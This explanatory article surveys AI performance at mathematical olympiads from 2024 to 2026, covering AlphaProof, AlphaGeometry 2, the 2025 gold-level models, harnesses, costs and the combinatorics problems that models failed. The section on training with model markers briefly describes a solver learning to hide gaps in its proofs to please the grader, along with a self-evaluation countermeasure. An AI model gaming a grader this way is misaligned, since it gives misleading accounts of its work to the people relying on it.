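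Solving an olympiad geometry problem often depends on adding the right point or line to the diagram. The rest may then follow from familiar facts about angles and circles. In AlphaGeometry 2, a language model suggests extra points, and a conventional program uses fixed rules to deduce everything it can from the enlarged diagram. If the deductions do not include the statement to be proved, the model suggests something else.

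For problem 4 of the 2024 IMO, which asks for a proof that two angles add up to 180°, AlphaGeometry 2 added a point that formed a right angle with two corners of the triangle. This created several pairs of similar triangles, and the proof followed from them. The program took 19 seconds after receiving the problem in its geometric language.

*Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) reports results on all the IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, divided into 50 tasks. AlphaGeometry 2 solved 42, compared with 27 for its predecessor and 40.9 for an average gold medallist. Its deduction program solved 16 without the language model. The rest required the model's suggestions and a large search. On 26 tasks that needed extra points in the diagram, using only the model's most likely suggestion each time solved two, and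 sampling 32 suggestions solved nine.

DeepMind's geometry experts saw "superhuman creativity" in many of the solutions. But in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025), a program with no training in geometry solved 25 of 30 IMO problems by adding points at random, as many as the first AlphaGeometry had. Simple rules for choosing the points raised this to 28. AlphaGeometry 2 solved all 30, so its language model did help, but most olympiad geometry needed fast deduction and many guesses more than insight. AlphaGeometry 2 also cannot express problems about inequalities or an unspecified number of points, or problems from other fields.

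### The six problems of 2024

The DeepMind team translated the contest problems into formal language by hand. Two former IMO gold medallists, Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, marked the solutions under the contest's rules. Myers had chaired the committee that selected that year's problems. The programs earned full marks on every problem they solved.

| Problem | Area | Contestants with full marks | Solved by |
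|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Algebra | Most | AlphaProof |
| 2 | Number theory | About a third | AlphaProof |
| 3 | Combinatorics | 8 | Neither |
| 4 | Geometry | Most | AlphaGeometry 2 |
| 5 | Combinatorics | About a third | Neither |
| 6 | Algebra | 5 | AlphaProof |

Four of the problems asked for an answer as well as a proof. Eric Wieser, a member of the DeepMind team, confirmed in *IMO results from Google DeepMind* (2024), a discussion on the Lean community's forum, that the input left these answers blank, although the Lean statements DeepMind published contain them. According to a passage from the *Nature* paper quoted in Wieser's *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)* (2025), the general-purpose language model Gemini 1.5 Pro generated hundreds of candidate answers with the help of short computer programs, and the candidates included the right answer to all four problems. AlphaProof then tried to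 prove or disprove them.

Problem 2 is to find all pairs of positive whole numbers *a* and *b* for which the greatest common divisor of *a*^*n* + *b* and *b*^*n* + *a* eventually stays the same as *n* grows. The only such pair is 1 and 1, which is easy to guess but harder to prove. The proof uses remainders after division by *ab* + 1. As *n* grows, the remainders of *a*^*n* and *b*^*n* repeat in a cycle. At one point in every cycle, both expressions are multiples of *ab* + 1, so if the greatest common divisor eventually stays the same, *ab* + 1 must divide it. At another point, both powers leave remainder 1, so *ab* + 1 must also divide both *b* + 1 and *a* + 1, which is impossible unless *a* and *b* are both 1.

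AlphaProof found this trick. Its proof was close to one of the nicest official solutions, according to *alphaproof and the imo*, a problem-by-problem blog post on the contest. The general-purpose models available in spring 2025 failed in about a dozen attempts, but one succeeded when given the trick as a hint.

AlphaProof's proof also contains some very strange steps. In the forum discussion, the mathematician Floris van Doorn noticed that the proof starts with an induction on the number 12, written as 10 + 2. Induction is a method for proving statements about every whole number, and there was no reason to use it here. AlphaProof did the entire proof inside the first case and then marked the second as trivial. Its training rewarded any proof that Lean accepted, so there was little pressure to remove pointless but harmless steps.

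Problem 6 is about functions on the rational numbers, which are the whole numbers and fractions. For every *x* and *y*, the function *f* has to satisfy at least one of two equations:

*f*(*x* + *f*(*y*)) = *f*(*x*) + *y*  or  *f*(*f*(*x*) + *y*) = *x* + *f*(*y*)

Contestants had to find the largest number of different values that *f*(*r*) + *f*(−*r*) can take for such a function, which is two. People usually start by proving general facts, for example that *f* never takes the same value twice, and then build on them. AlphaProof instead substituted one expression after another into the equations and worked through a very long list of cases. According to the blog post, the argument contains no general statement about *f* and is about as low-level as a solution could be.

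AlphaProof solved neither combinatorics problem, partly because such problems are awkward to express in Lean. Hubert recalled that the team let it run for another day on problem 3 because it seemed close to earning a single point, but it did not succeed.

### How much the conditions matter

Contestants had nine hours for all six problems, whereas AlphaProof took up to three days on a single problem. In the thread that Wieser started, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, asked whether anyone could claim a silver medal on those terms, since the students would also have solved far more in three days. This is a good objection to calling the result a silver medal, but a weaker one to treating it as evidence of ability, because faster chips can shorten the time without changing the method. Gowers said on X that he expected solving times to fall, Scientific American reported.

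The hand translation matters more for generality. Nearly every job involves working out what a question in ordinary language means, and AlphaProof did none of this. DeepMind's staff reportedly needed more than a day to state problem 5 in Lean. Automatic translation already partly worked in geometry, where Chervonyi and colleagues used Gemini to translate 33 of 44 past problems correctly. But this ability was Gemini's, and it would not have helped AlphaProof with anything that could not be expressed in Lean.

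Problem 6 is the best evidence of AlphaProof's mathematical ability, but the fact that only five contestants solved it makes AlphaProof's solution look more impressive than it was. The problem came at the end of a four-and-a-half-hour paper, and some contestants may have left it blank to work on easier ones. Much of its difficulty for people also lies in keeping track of many intermediate results, which is easy for a computer. A system without broad mathematical ability therefore had a better chance of solving it than the contestants' results suggest.

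AlphaProof could not have tried everything, however, because there are infinitely many possible functions and substitutions. It had to choose substitutions that advanced the proof. Recall is also an unlikely explanation, since the problem was new and the proof resembled none of the human solutions that the blog post's author had seen. This is evidence against a claim by Teodoro Calonge, a computer scientist at the University of Valladolid, in Science Media Centre Spain's *An AI system could win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad* (2025). He argued that such systems make small changes to exercises in a vast database. The Lean developer Kim Morrison thought the odd syntax showed that AlphaProof learned more by playing against Lean than by reading human proofs.

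AlphaProof is thus good evidence for the narrow claim, and for a limited version of the mathematical claim that covers algebra, number theory and some university subjects but not combinatorics. It is hardly any evidence of general ability, since the system could only prove Lean statements. It is better evidence about the training method. The approach behind AlphaZero had already worked for three board games, and it also worked for proofs, which have no fixed set of legal moves. But both successes depended on checking results automatically, so AlphaProof's score doesn't show how the method would do in fields where that isn't possible.

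Mathematicians disagreed about whether the result was a guide to research. Gowers thought AlphaProof's methods were not limited to olympiads and that a program able to answer a wide range of mathematicians' questions might be close. Buzzard was pessimistic because, like Litt, he thought the IMO needs only a limited set of techniques. Morrison had in mind the more modest use of proving lemmas, since researchers often think of one that would help with a larger problem. Even an incomprehensible proof would tell them that the lemma was true and the idea worth pursuing.

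Buzzard admitted that he would be hard to satisfy, because he would suspect that a system had seen the proof of any known theorem. The only competition he could think of that avoided this problem was to prove the Riemann hypothesis in Lean, which "everyone knows" is ridiculous. Will Sawin, another mathematician in the thread, instead suggested a list of 573 open problems, many of them easy enough that people were frequently solving new ones. Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis a little over two years later, but Claude is a general-purpose language model and not a descendant of AlphaProof.

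### From specialised provers to general models

Specialised Lean systems kept improving. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) lists several, including Harmonic's Aristotle, which reached gold level on the 2025 IMO problems. Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam, and AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent solved all 12.

Meanwhile, general-purpose language models became good enough to write Lean proofs. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) reports nine open problems that Gemini solved by writing Lean proofs and using the error messages to correct them. AlphaProof alone solved none of the nine. Smaller versions of Gemini also solved none, so access to Lean was not enough without a capable model. The DeepMind team saw a shift from specialised systems towards simple loops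 of this kind.

The change is especially clear on PutnamBench, a collection of Putnam problems in Lean. Shortly before the 2025 IMO, the best published score was 1.5%, although DeepMind had not yet released AlphaProof's results. In November 2026, *Eureka* (2026) reported that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a freely downloadable general-purpose model, had proved 670 of the 672 problems using feedback from Lean, without task-specific training.

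## From gold in 2025 to full marks in 2026: proofs in ordinary language

In July 2025, a year after AlphaProof's silver-level score, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a language model had scored 35 out of 42 on the new IMO problems, exactly the gold cutoff. Both models solved problems 1 to 5 and failed on problem 6. They read the problems in the official wording, with no translation into Lean, and wrote proofs in ordinary prose within the contestants' time limits.

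A model that can write proofs in ordinary language might also be able to write a legal argument or an engineering report, which AlphaProof could not do. But prose proofs need human markers, and the two companies disclosed much less about their methods than DeepMind eventually did about AlphaProof. The scores were therefore more relevant to general ability but harder to interpret.

### Two gold-level scores

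IMO coordinators marked Google's proofs using the same criteria they use for students. The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the score of 35 points and said the graders found most of the solutions easy to follow (Luong and Lockhart, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*). OpenAI instead recruited three former IMO medallists to grade its proofs, and all three had to agree on each score.

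| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Markers | Three former medallists, recruited by OpenAI | IMO coordinators |
| Tools | No internet, calculator or other tools | Natural language only, with no formal prover |
| Disclosed training | New general-purpose reinforcement learning, curated mathematical data | Extra reinforcement learning on problem-solving and theorem-proving data |
| Disclosed help with the IMO | None | A collection of good solutions, general hints |
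| Parallel attempts | Not disclosed | Yes, but not how many |
| Computation | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

People objected to OpenAI's timing as well as its marking. The company announced its score on Saturday 19 July, after the closing ceremony but before the closing party. Google waited until Monday. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said the IMO Board had originally asked AI companies not to announce their results until experts had verified them and the students had received their acclaim. Noam Brown of OpenAI said a board member had asked the company only to wait until after the ceremony. Brown also said the IMO had invited OpenAI to a Lean version of the contest about two months earlier, but never to one in natural language.

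Official marking had limits too. The IMO confirmed that Google's answers were complete and correct but, as Luong and Lockhart acknowledge, did not validate the system or the process that produced them. A participant's blog post, *IMO 2025* (2025), calls claims of official grading "misrepresentations at best", arguing that consulting a few individual coordinators is very different from marking through channels that all the officials endorse.

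The dispute matters little for whether the proofs were right, because both companies published them. In *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, the coordinator thought both models' answers to problems 1, 4 and 5 would most likely all get full marks, although OpenAI's answer to problem 4 went on for a long time without making progress. On problem 1, OpenAI's model took the approach the coordinator would expect from most people. Google's took a less intuitive but neater one, which made the coordinator slightly suspicious that its training had included an equivalent problem.

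How the models found the proofs is a more serious question. The mathematician Terence Tao asked people to imagine a team leader who lets six students work on the same problem together, submits only their best solution, and quietly withdraws the team if they find no solution. Students who might not reach bronze under normal rules could then reliably reach gold. A computer can do the same within the time limit of four and a half hours by running many attempts at once. Tao declined to comment on any self-reported result whose method the company had not disclosed before the contest.

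The results the public heard about were also partly selected. According to the news report *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement*, OpenAI's team had not originally planned to try the IMO but decided to after seeing promising test results.

### What the companies meant by "general-purpose"

In the same report, OpenAI said that "this wasn't a system built for math". Brown likewise contrasted the model with specialised game-playing programs, but he also said that the preceding months of work had involved collecting, curating and training on high-quality mathematical data. OpenAI was therefore claiming that its techniques were general, which could be true even if the model had practised mathematics a great deal.

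Google started from Gemini, also a general-purpose model, and used its Deep Think mode, which explores several possible solutions at once and combines them. Google then trained it further on mathematical reasoning and gave it instructions for the IMO. Luong and Lockhart also mention "access to a curated corpus" of solutions but don't say whether the model could consult them during the contest, which would have made it partly an open-book exam.

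Outsiders could not check most of this. The Decoder reported that critics faulted OpenAI for withholding the model's architecture, training data and costs, and questioned how far the result would extend to other fields. In April 2026, *QED-Nano* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) still described the training behind the gold-level systems as largely undisclosed. To test whether these models had general ability, researchers would have needed to give them other kinds of work, but neither model was publicly available in July 2025.

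### How a model can learn from proofs that no program can check

When no program can score an attempted proof, developers can have a second language model mark it, ideally with a reference solution and a marking scheme. The model being trained writes several proofs of the same statement, the second model scores them, and training makes the reasoning behind the higher-scoring proofs more likely.

The obvious risk is that the solver learns to write for the marker's approval, since a proof that glosses over its weakest step may score better than one that states the gap. One way to reduce this risk is to have the solver assess its own work. For *Nemotron 3 Labs Ultra Math RL*, a model specialised for mathematics and released in September 2026, NVIDIA used 9,597 hard proof problems and asked for a rigorous solution and a self-evaluation each time. If training rewards an accurate evaluation as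 well as a good proof, the model earns more reward by reporting a gap than by hiding it.

Judging proofs also helps in the contest itself. If a model solves a problem in one attempt out of ten, 32 attempts have a 97% chance of producing at least one correct proof, but the model still has to identify it. Feedbagel's *MaxProof* describes a system that uses a single model to write a population of proofs, check and revise them, and pick a winner by tournament. The system scored 35 on the 2025 IMO problems.

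These methods weaken the argument that reinforcement learning works only where a program can check the result. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, the interviewer said the team's techniques for hard-to-verify tasks extend "far beyond competition math". That may be true, but olympiad proofs are among the easiest of these tasks to verify. A business plan, for example, has no reference solution, and two competent readers may never agree on whether it is good.

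### What publicly available models could do in 2025

Researchers at ETH Zurich and Sofia's INSAIT institute run MathArena, a project that tests models on new contests before the problems can enter their training data. In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave the 2025 IMO problems to six publicly available models. Each model wrote 32 proofs per problem, then judged them in a knockout tournament to select one. The researchers repeated this four times, and two people marked each chosen proof without knowing which model had written it.

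None of the models reached the bronze cutoff of 19 points. GPT-5, which came out after the contest, averaged 16, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro (13.3), o3 (7), o4-mini (6), Grok 4 (5) and DeepSeek-R1 (2.9). No model averaged more than 0.3 points out of 7 on problem 2, the geometry problem. When Gemini could not find a proof, it often cited theorems that do not exist. One marker who looked at a sample of the unselected proofs thought that without the tournament the scores would probably have been below 10%.

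Huang and Yang (2025) then got five complete solutions from the same public models. Their paper, *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, describes a harness, which is code that calls a model repeatedly to draft, check and revise a proof. The model first writes a solution and tries to improve it. The harness then prompts it to act as a strict marker and list every error and gap. The model may drop objections that seem mistaken, and it revises the proof to deal with the rest. The checking and revision repeat until the proof passes five checks in a row or the harness ends the attempt.

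Five checks catch far more errors than one if their mistakes are independent. A checker that misses a fatal error 30% of the time would miss it five times in a row only about once in 400. But requiring a proof to pass all five checks also rejects more sound proofs. If a checker wrongly objects to a sound proof 10% of the time, the proof would pass five times in a row only 59% of the time. As with voting, repetition helps little when the model has the same misconception every time.

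By Huang and Yang's count, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5 each solved five of the six problems with this harness. Part of the gain came from more thinking time. Gemini could use at most 32,768 reasoning tokens per call, which Huang and Yang found too few for a typical IMO problem, and each extra step gave it a new allowance. The coordinator wrote in the post that, in the version of the paper then available, Gemini had solved the problems "with the hints". In the October version's solver prompt, Huang and Yang ask for rigour and honesty about gaps but suggest no approach to any particular problem.

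A contest held after Huang and Yang released their code provided a better test. MathArena ran the harness on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for University Students, where Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94.5% with it and 57.7% without it. Among the 434 human participants, those scores would have ranked third and 92nd.

The harness result supports Epoch AI's view that the gold-level scores drew on ability that models already had. OpenAI and Google may have needed less of a breakthrough than their announcements suggested. But public models could evidently do much more mathematics than a single attempt showed. Their main shortcoming was that they didn't keep checking and revising a promising draft until it became a proof.

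### 2026: full marks

Huawei's system Celia and a system from Xiaohongshu (RedNote in English) each scored 42 out of 42 on the IMO problems in July 2026, a score that only seven of the 666 contestants achieved. GMA News reported that the companies had to submit solutions within a time limit and received the problems after the students had sat the papers. RedNote said that the rules forbade human intervention and that the IMO's organisers graded the proofs.

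RedNote used a variant of dots-note-3.0, which *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) describes as the lightest of three related models. *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview* (van Weelie, 2026) reports that RedNote put the variant inside an internal harness that generated proofs recursively and used tools to evaluate and improve them. The model RedNote released in August differs from the one it used in the contest, so people who download it may not get the same results. Huawei revealed even less about its method. These scores are the most secure because they were officially marked, but they are poor evidence of what a model can do without elaborate help.

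Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports a test, marked by the company itself, in which its general-purpose model Claude Opus 5 wrote four separate solutions to each of the six problems with no harness and no tools. Three language models, two of them Anthropic's own, marked each solution against a scheme that another model had drafted and Anthropic had checked against public solutions. They accepted all 24. Human experts then marked one solution per problem, chosen in advance by its position in the packet, and gave each 7 out of 7.

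People confirmed six of the proofs, and only models judged the other 18. One attempt ran out of space, and Anthropic reran it with a lower effort setting. These are small reservations. The training data ended in May, two months before the contest, and nobody picked the best of many attempts.

A model that was right only 88% of the time would get 24 out of 24 about once in 20 tries, and four attempts at one problem are less informative than one attempt at each of four problems. But results on larger sets of problems are similar. In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (2026), human experts gave Google's research system Aletheia 95.1% on the advanced part of IMO-ProofBench, 30 problems ranging up to the hardest IMO level.

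NVIDIA also reported a gold-level score in 2026, for a combination of models that included its specialised mathematics model. It released that model's weights, so anyone can download and run it, along with the training recipe and the submitted proofs. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, a technical report by Blakeman, Thomas and colleagues (2026), describes the method. Outsiders can therefore investigate this system in ways that were not possible with the two from 2025.

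NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, a much smaller model, had already reached gold level on the 2025 problems. It has 30 billion parameters and uses about three billion of them at a time. One of its developers, who won an IMO gold medal in 2015, marked the proofs. The result is weaker evidence than a score on new problems, because the 2025 problems and solutions had been public for months.

Deedy Das, a technology investor, said on LinkedIn that he had given the 2026 problems to four leading models and that all four got full marks. One was Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. But Kimi K3 scored only 35 in a test by the software company Cline. Such differences are unsurprising when testers use different settings and markers, but they are a reason not to take any one private score too seriously.

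### What a gold medal costs

In *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* (2026), Cline ran eight models on the 2026 problems. Other language models marked the proofs without being told which model wrote each one. Six of the eight models tested scored at least 29, the gold cutoff. The table compares some of these results with MathArena's from the year before.

| Model | IMO problems | Score out of 42 | Cost |
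|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 16 | $53.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 13.3 | $107.99 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 | 2.9 | $14.88 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2026 | 42 | $3.23 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2026 | 41 | $17.20 |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 35 | $5.13 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 2026 | 30 | $0.12 |

The 12-cent gold is less certain than it sounds. Cline ran each model several times and kept its best score on each problem, but the price covers only one run. DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight model, fully solved only three problems. Its other nine points were partial credit, where markers have the most discretion, and it would have earned silver with two fewer points.

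Much of the fall in cost shown in the table also comes from making fewer attempts. MathArena's 2025 prices cover 32 attempts at each problem as well as the tournament. Divided by 32, GPT-5's price is less than $1.70 for one attempt at all six problems, about half what GPT-5.6 Sol cost a year later. The top models therefore did not get cheaper per attempt, but they became so much more likely to succeed that the other 31 attempts were unnecessary. The cost per attempt of DeepSeek's models did fall, by a factor of nearly four, and their results also improved greatly.

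### What the changes add to the score

Unlike AlphaProof, the 2025 systems came from general-purpose models and didn't need people to translate the problems into formal language, but their scores could still have come from a vast hidden search rather than general ability. Claude Opus 5's result is hard to explain that way, because it used no harness and was limited to 256,000 tokens per attempt.

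Practice remains a plausible alternative explanation. NVIDIA drew its 9,597 training problems from a forum for competition mathematics, and a model with only three billion active parameters reached gold level after related training. Developers may therefore be able to train models in olympiad skill fairly cheaply, much as they once did with chess. Cline counters that DeepSeek did not train V4 Flash specifically for olympiads. But the model's training data almost certainly included thousands of contest problems, and Cline could not inspect that data.

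Falling costs also make the medal weaker evidence, because a contest that most strong models pass cannot distinguish between them, even if they differ greatly in everything else. By late 2026, reaching gold level showed little more than that a new model was a competent recent one.

The increase in reliability is more informative than the extra seven points. In 2025, a typical unselected proof from a public model was so weak that the model had to generate dozens and try to select a good one. A year later, one model's first attempt at each of the six problems was correct. A researcher who wants a proof of a new lemma has no official solution to check attempts against, so a model that is usually right the first time is far more useful than one that produces a correct proof somewhere among 32 drafts.

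## The olympiad problems that AI systems failed

The best AI systems failed problems 3 and 5 of the 2024 olympiad and problem 6 of the 2025 olympiad, all in combinatorics. Few standard techniques apply to these problems, so a system that only applied such techniques, however quickly, would probably fail on these in particular. The failures are therefore better evidence than the medals of what the systems lacked.

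### Why combinatorics was hard

In problem 5 of 2024, a snail must cross a board of 2,024 rows and 2,023 columns from top to bottom. Every row except the first and last contains one hidden monster, and no column contains more than one. Meeting a monster sends the snail back to the top, but it remembers where the monster was. Contestants had to find the fewest attempts that guarantee the snail can cross.

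The answer is three, and the size of the board hardly matters. On the first attempt, the snail walks along the second row until it meets the monster, say in column 10. The rest of column 10 must then be safe, and the snail can enter it below the monster through column 9 or column 11 of the third row. At most one of those two squares has a monster, so the snail tries one on the second attempt and, if that fails, the other on the third. A monster at the end of the second row needs a separate argument with a staircase-shaped path. Two attempts are not enough, because the first squares the snail enters in the second and third rows could both have monsters.

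This solution uses almost no mathematical knowledge, but the solver has to invent the route. Problem 3 was about a sequence in which each term, from some point on, counts how many times the previous term has already appeared. Contestants had to prove that at least one of the two sets of terms, odd-numbered or even-numbered, eventually repeats in a cycle. Epoch AI saw no way to solve either problem by routine work; contestants had to understand some deeper structure to make progress.

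Algebra and number theory problems usually offer an obvious way to start. In problem 3 of 2025, for example, a divisibility condition holds for every pair of positive whole numbers, so a solver can learn something from each substitution, and trying prime numbers leads to the solution. Combinatorics problems tend to define their own objects, which have no established theory. Many also ask for the largest or smallest possible number, so the solver has to invent an arrangement and then prove, usually by a different argument, that no other arrangement does better.

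Language models had the same difficulty as AlphaProof with the snail problem. Epoch AI ran OpenAI's o4-mini on it 100 times without getting a correct answer. Later in 2025, Epoch AI gave the public version of Google's Deep Think ten attempts at the snail problem and ten at problem 6 of 2024, the algebra problem that AlphaProof had solved. All 20 attempts failed, although solutions to both problems had been online for a year. Language models at the time were therefore weak in more than combinatorics.

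### Problem 6 of 2025 on a small grid

In Problem 6 of 2025, the solver places rectangular tiles of any size on a grid of 2,025 × 2,025 squares. The tiles cannot overlap, and they must leave exactly one square uncovered in each row and each column. The solver must find the smallest number of tiles needed.

On a 4 × 4 grid, the obvious method is to leave the diagonal bare and cover the rest of each row with strips. This takes six tiles, shown here as letters, with dots for the bare squares:

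```
. A A A
B . C C
D D . E
F F F .
```

A better choice is to leave bare column 2 in the first row, column 4 in the second, column 1 in the third and column 3 in the fourth. Five tiles then cover the rest:

```
A . B B
A C C .
. C C D
E E . D
```

Tile C has a bare square against each of its four sides, which is impossible when the bare squares lie along the diagonal. With these bare squares, four tiles would not be enough. The four corners and the square in row 2, column 2 each need their own tile, because any rectangle containing two of these five squares also contains a bare one.

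The pattern extends to any *n* × *n* grid where *n* is a perfect square. Square tiles with sides of length √*n* fill the middle, and smaller tiles fill the edges. The number of tiles is

(√*n* − 1)² + 4(√*n* − 1) = *n* + 2√*n* − 3

For the 4 × 4 grid, this gives one central tile and four at the edges. For *n* = 2,025, whose square root is 45, it gives 1,936 large tiles and 176 smaller ones, or 2,112 in all. The diagonal method needs 2*n* − 2 tiles, or 4,048. Evan Chen, the US team's coach, adds in *IMO 2025 Solution Notes* (2025) that the formula also works when *n* is not a perfect square, if one rounds the result up.

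A full proof also has to rule out every other choice of bare squares. One way is to use the Erdős–Szekeres theorem, which shows that if the positions of the *n* bare squares are read from left to right, the lengths of the longest rising and longest falling sequences have a product of at least *n*, and so a sum of at least 2√*n*. The solver uses these two sequences to pick *n* + 2√*n* − 3 squares, no two of which can share a tile, just like the five squares above.

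According to the software developer Simon Willison, only six of the 630 contestants got full marks on Problem 6 of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and just 55 others got any points. Finding the 4 × 4 pattern is not enough to solve it. The blog post *IMO 2025 Q6* extends that pattern by treating each 4 × 4 block as one square of a larger 4 × 4 pattern. This takes 25 tiles on a 16 × 16 grid, but 21 are enough if the central tiles grow with the grid.

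Small cases can also be misleading. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Vibe Reasoning*, describe how GPT-5 confidently answered 4,048 when they first asked it for a solution. They then told it to check small grids with a program, which found these minimum numbers of tiles:

| Size of grid (*n*) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal method, 2*n* − 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 |
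| GPT-5's second guess, (3*n* − 1)/2 rounded down | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 10 | 11 | 13 |
| True minimum | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 10 | 11 | 12 |

GPT-5's second guess matches the true minimum for every grid up to 8 × 8, but it would give 3,037 for the contest problem, which is still far too high. GPT-5 found the correct formula only after a person suggested focusing on perfect squares. Gemini 3 Pro then wrote the proof that no arrangement does better.

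Wu and colleagues conclude that the models already had the knowledge they needed and lacked only the judgement to apply it. Their experiment is weak evidence for this, since the answer had been public for months and the suggestion about perfect squares was a large hint. But the experiment does show that GPT-5's first mistake was avoidable. The model could write a program that refuted its answer on a 4 × 4 grid, but didn't until somebody told it to. OpenAI's gold-level model may have been better in this respect. Epoch AI reported that, according to an OpenAI researcher, it at least knew it did not have the right answer to problem 6.

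### Algebra in place of a picture

Problem 1 of 2025 was the easiest of the year for people, but none of the public models MathArena tested solved it. It involves dots arranged in a triangle, with *n* dots along each side, and *n* straight lines that together pass through all the dots. A line is "sunny" if it is not parallel to any side of the triangle. Contestants had to find how many of the lines can be sunny, and the answer is none, one or three.

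The main step is showing that if *n* is at least 4, one of the lines must run along a side of the triangle. There are 3(*n* − 1) dots on the triangle's edge, and a line that isn't a side can pass through at most two of them. If no line ran along a side, the *n* lines would cover at most 2*n* of these dots, which is too few. Removing the side line and its dots leaves a smaller triangle with one fewer line and the same number of sunny lines. Repeating this leads to a triangle with three dots on each side, which has only a few cases to check.

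The two gold-level models also reduced the problem to the smallest triangle. Epoch AI noticed that they used paragraphs of algebra to justify a step that Chen explains in one sentence. It suspected that the models could not picture the smaller triangle left after removing a side, and needed extra thinking time to find an algebraic substitute.

Similarly, OpenAI's model solved problem 2, the geometry problem, analytically, by turning the diagram into calculations, and so did NVIDIA's much smaller Nemotron-Cascade 2. Gemini Deep Think gave a more geometric proof. People rarely have time for the calculations in a contest, but a model can do pages of them quickly. The resulting proof is just as valid and shouldn't lose points for its method. But we should be cautious about treating it as evidence of general spatial ability, because calculation can replace spatial reasoning only when the picture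 is easy to express in equations.

### Whether the 2025 gold was informative

Epoch AI's argument that the 2025 gold taught us little relies on difficulty ratings. Chen's *Math Olympiad Hardness Scale (MOHS)* (2025) rates problems in steps of five from 0 (too easy for the IMO) to 50 ("brutal"), with a few higher ratings for problems unsuitable for an exam. The table gives the ratings of problems from two years and the results of the best AI systems at the time.

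| Problem | 2024 area and rating | AI result | 2025 area and rating | AI result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Algebra, 5 | Solved | Combinatorics, 5 | Solved |
| 2 | Number theory, 25 | Solved | Geometry, 20 | Solved |
| 3 | Combinatorics, 45 | Failed | Number theory, 25 | Solved |
| 4 | Geometry, 10 | Solved | Number theory, 15 | Solved |
| 5 | Combinatorics, 35 | Failed | Algebra, 15 | Solved |
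| 6 | Algebra, 40 | Solved | Combinatorics, 50 | Failed |

Five of the 2025 problems were rated 25 or below, which had happened in only one other year since 2000. The sixth was one of only three problems rated 50 in that period. The contest therefore did not test the new models on problems rated between 25 and 50. On those, they might have done worse than AlphaProof, which had solved a problem rated 40, or much better.

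Models had also already solved problems at this level. In May 2025, Google announced that Deep Think had solved a problem rated 30 from that year's USAMO, the US national olympiad. The public Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the IMO problem rated 25 in one of its four runs for MathArena. Epoch AI read the gold-level proofs and found nothing that earlier models had not demonstrated, since solvers could do most of the first five problems by taking the obvious next step.

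The ratings are a rough guide to what is difficult for an AI system. Chen calls them subjective and tells readers not to take them seriously. They also reflect how hard a problem is for well-trained students. AlphaProof solved a problem rated 40 but failed on one rated 35, and the public models failed on problem 1 of 2025, which is rated only 5. That problem was probably harder for a language model than its rating suggests, which slightly weakens Epoch AI's case.

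Epoch AI thought that the models had become more reliable. Each company could submit only one solution to each problem, and both submitted five solutions with no logical gaps. A system that solved such problems 80% of the time would get all five right about a third of the time, and two independent systems would both succeed about one time in nine. Even if the companies chose from many drafts, their models had to recognise a sound proof without an official solution to check it against.

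The gold medal was a large improvement in a short time. In March 2025, *Proof or Bluff?* reported that the best model averaged less than 25% on that year's USAMO, with flawed logic and unjustified assumptions among the main faults. Epoch AI pointed out that reliably avoiding such faults matters far beyond mathematics, wherever people can recognise good work but a program can't check it. So the medal was useful evidence that AI systems could tell a finished argument from a plausible one when the reasoning was not too difficult, though it showed little about how hard a problem they could solve.

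### What still fails in late 2026

Problem 3 of the 2026 IMO was another combinatorics problem with no obvious method. Two players share a stick of length 1. The first marks up to *n* points on it, and then the second marks up to *n* more. They cut the stick at all the marks and take turns choosing pieces, with the first player choosing first. Contestants had to find how much of the stick the first player can be sure of getting.

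If each player makes one mark, the first player can guarantee two-thirds of the stick by marking it a third of the way along. If each player makes *n* marks, the first player can guarantee 2^*n* ÷ (2^(*n*+1) − 1) of it. Evan Chen's *IMO 2026 Solution Notes* (2026) shows how the second player can prevent the first from getting more. The first player's marks create *n* + 1 segments, and there are so many ways to group them that two groups must have nearly the same total length. The second player finds two such groups and marks them to produce matching pairs of pieces, which the players then share equally. Chen also gives an example with five segments for which every version of a more natural plan fails. In that plan, the second player repeatedly takes the two longest pieces and either halves one or cuts it to match the other.

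The best models can now solve such problems. All four of Claude Opus 5's solutions to problem 3 passed Anthropic's marking, and GPT-5.6 Sol got full marks on it in Cline's test. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) describes a harness that used GPT-5.6 to prove all six problems in Lean, along with all 672 undergraduate problems in PutnamBench. The best systems can now solve problems of every olympiad type stated in words. They could still fail on individual problems, since a contest has only six. At least seven contestants solved each of the 2026 problems, so none was clearly as hard as problem 6 of 2025, which six solved.

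Cline's results by problem show where weaker models still fail. Each score out of 7 is the model's best from several attempts.

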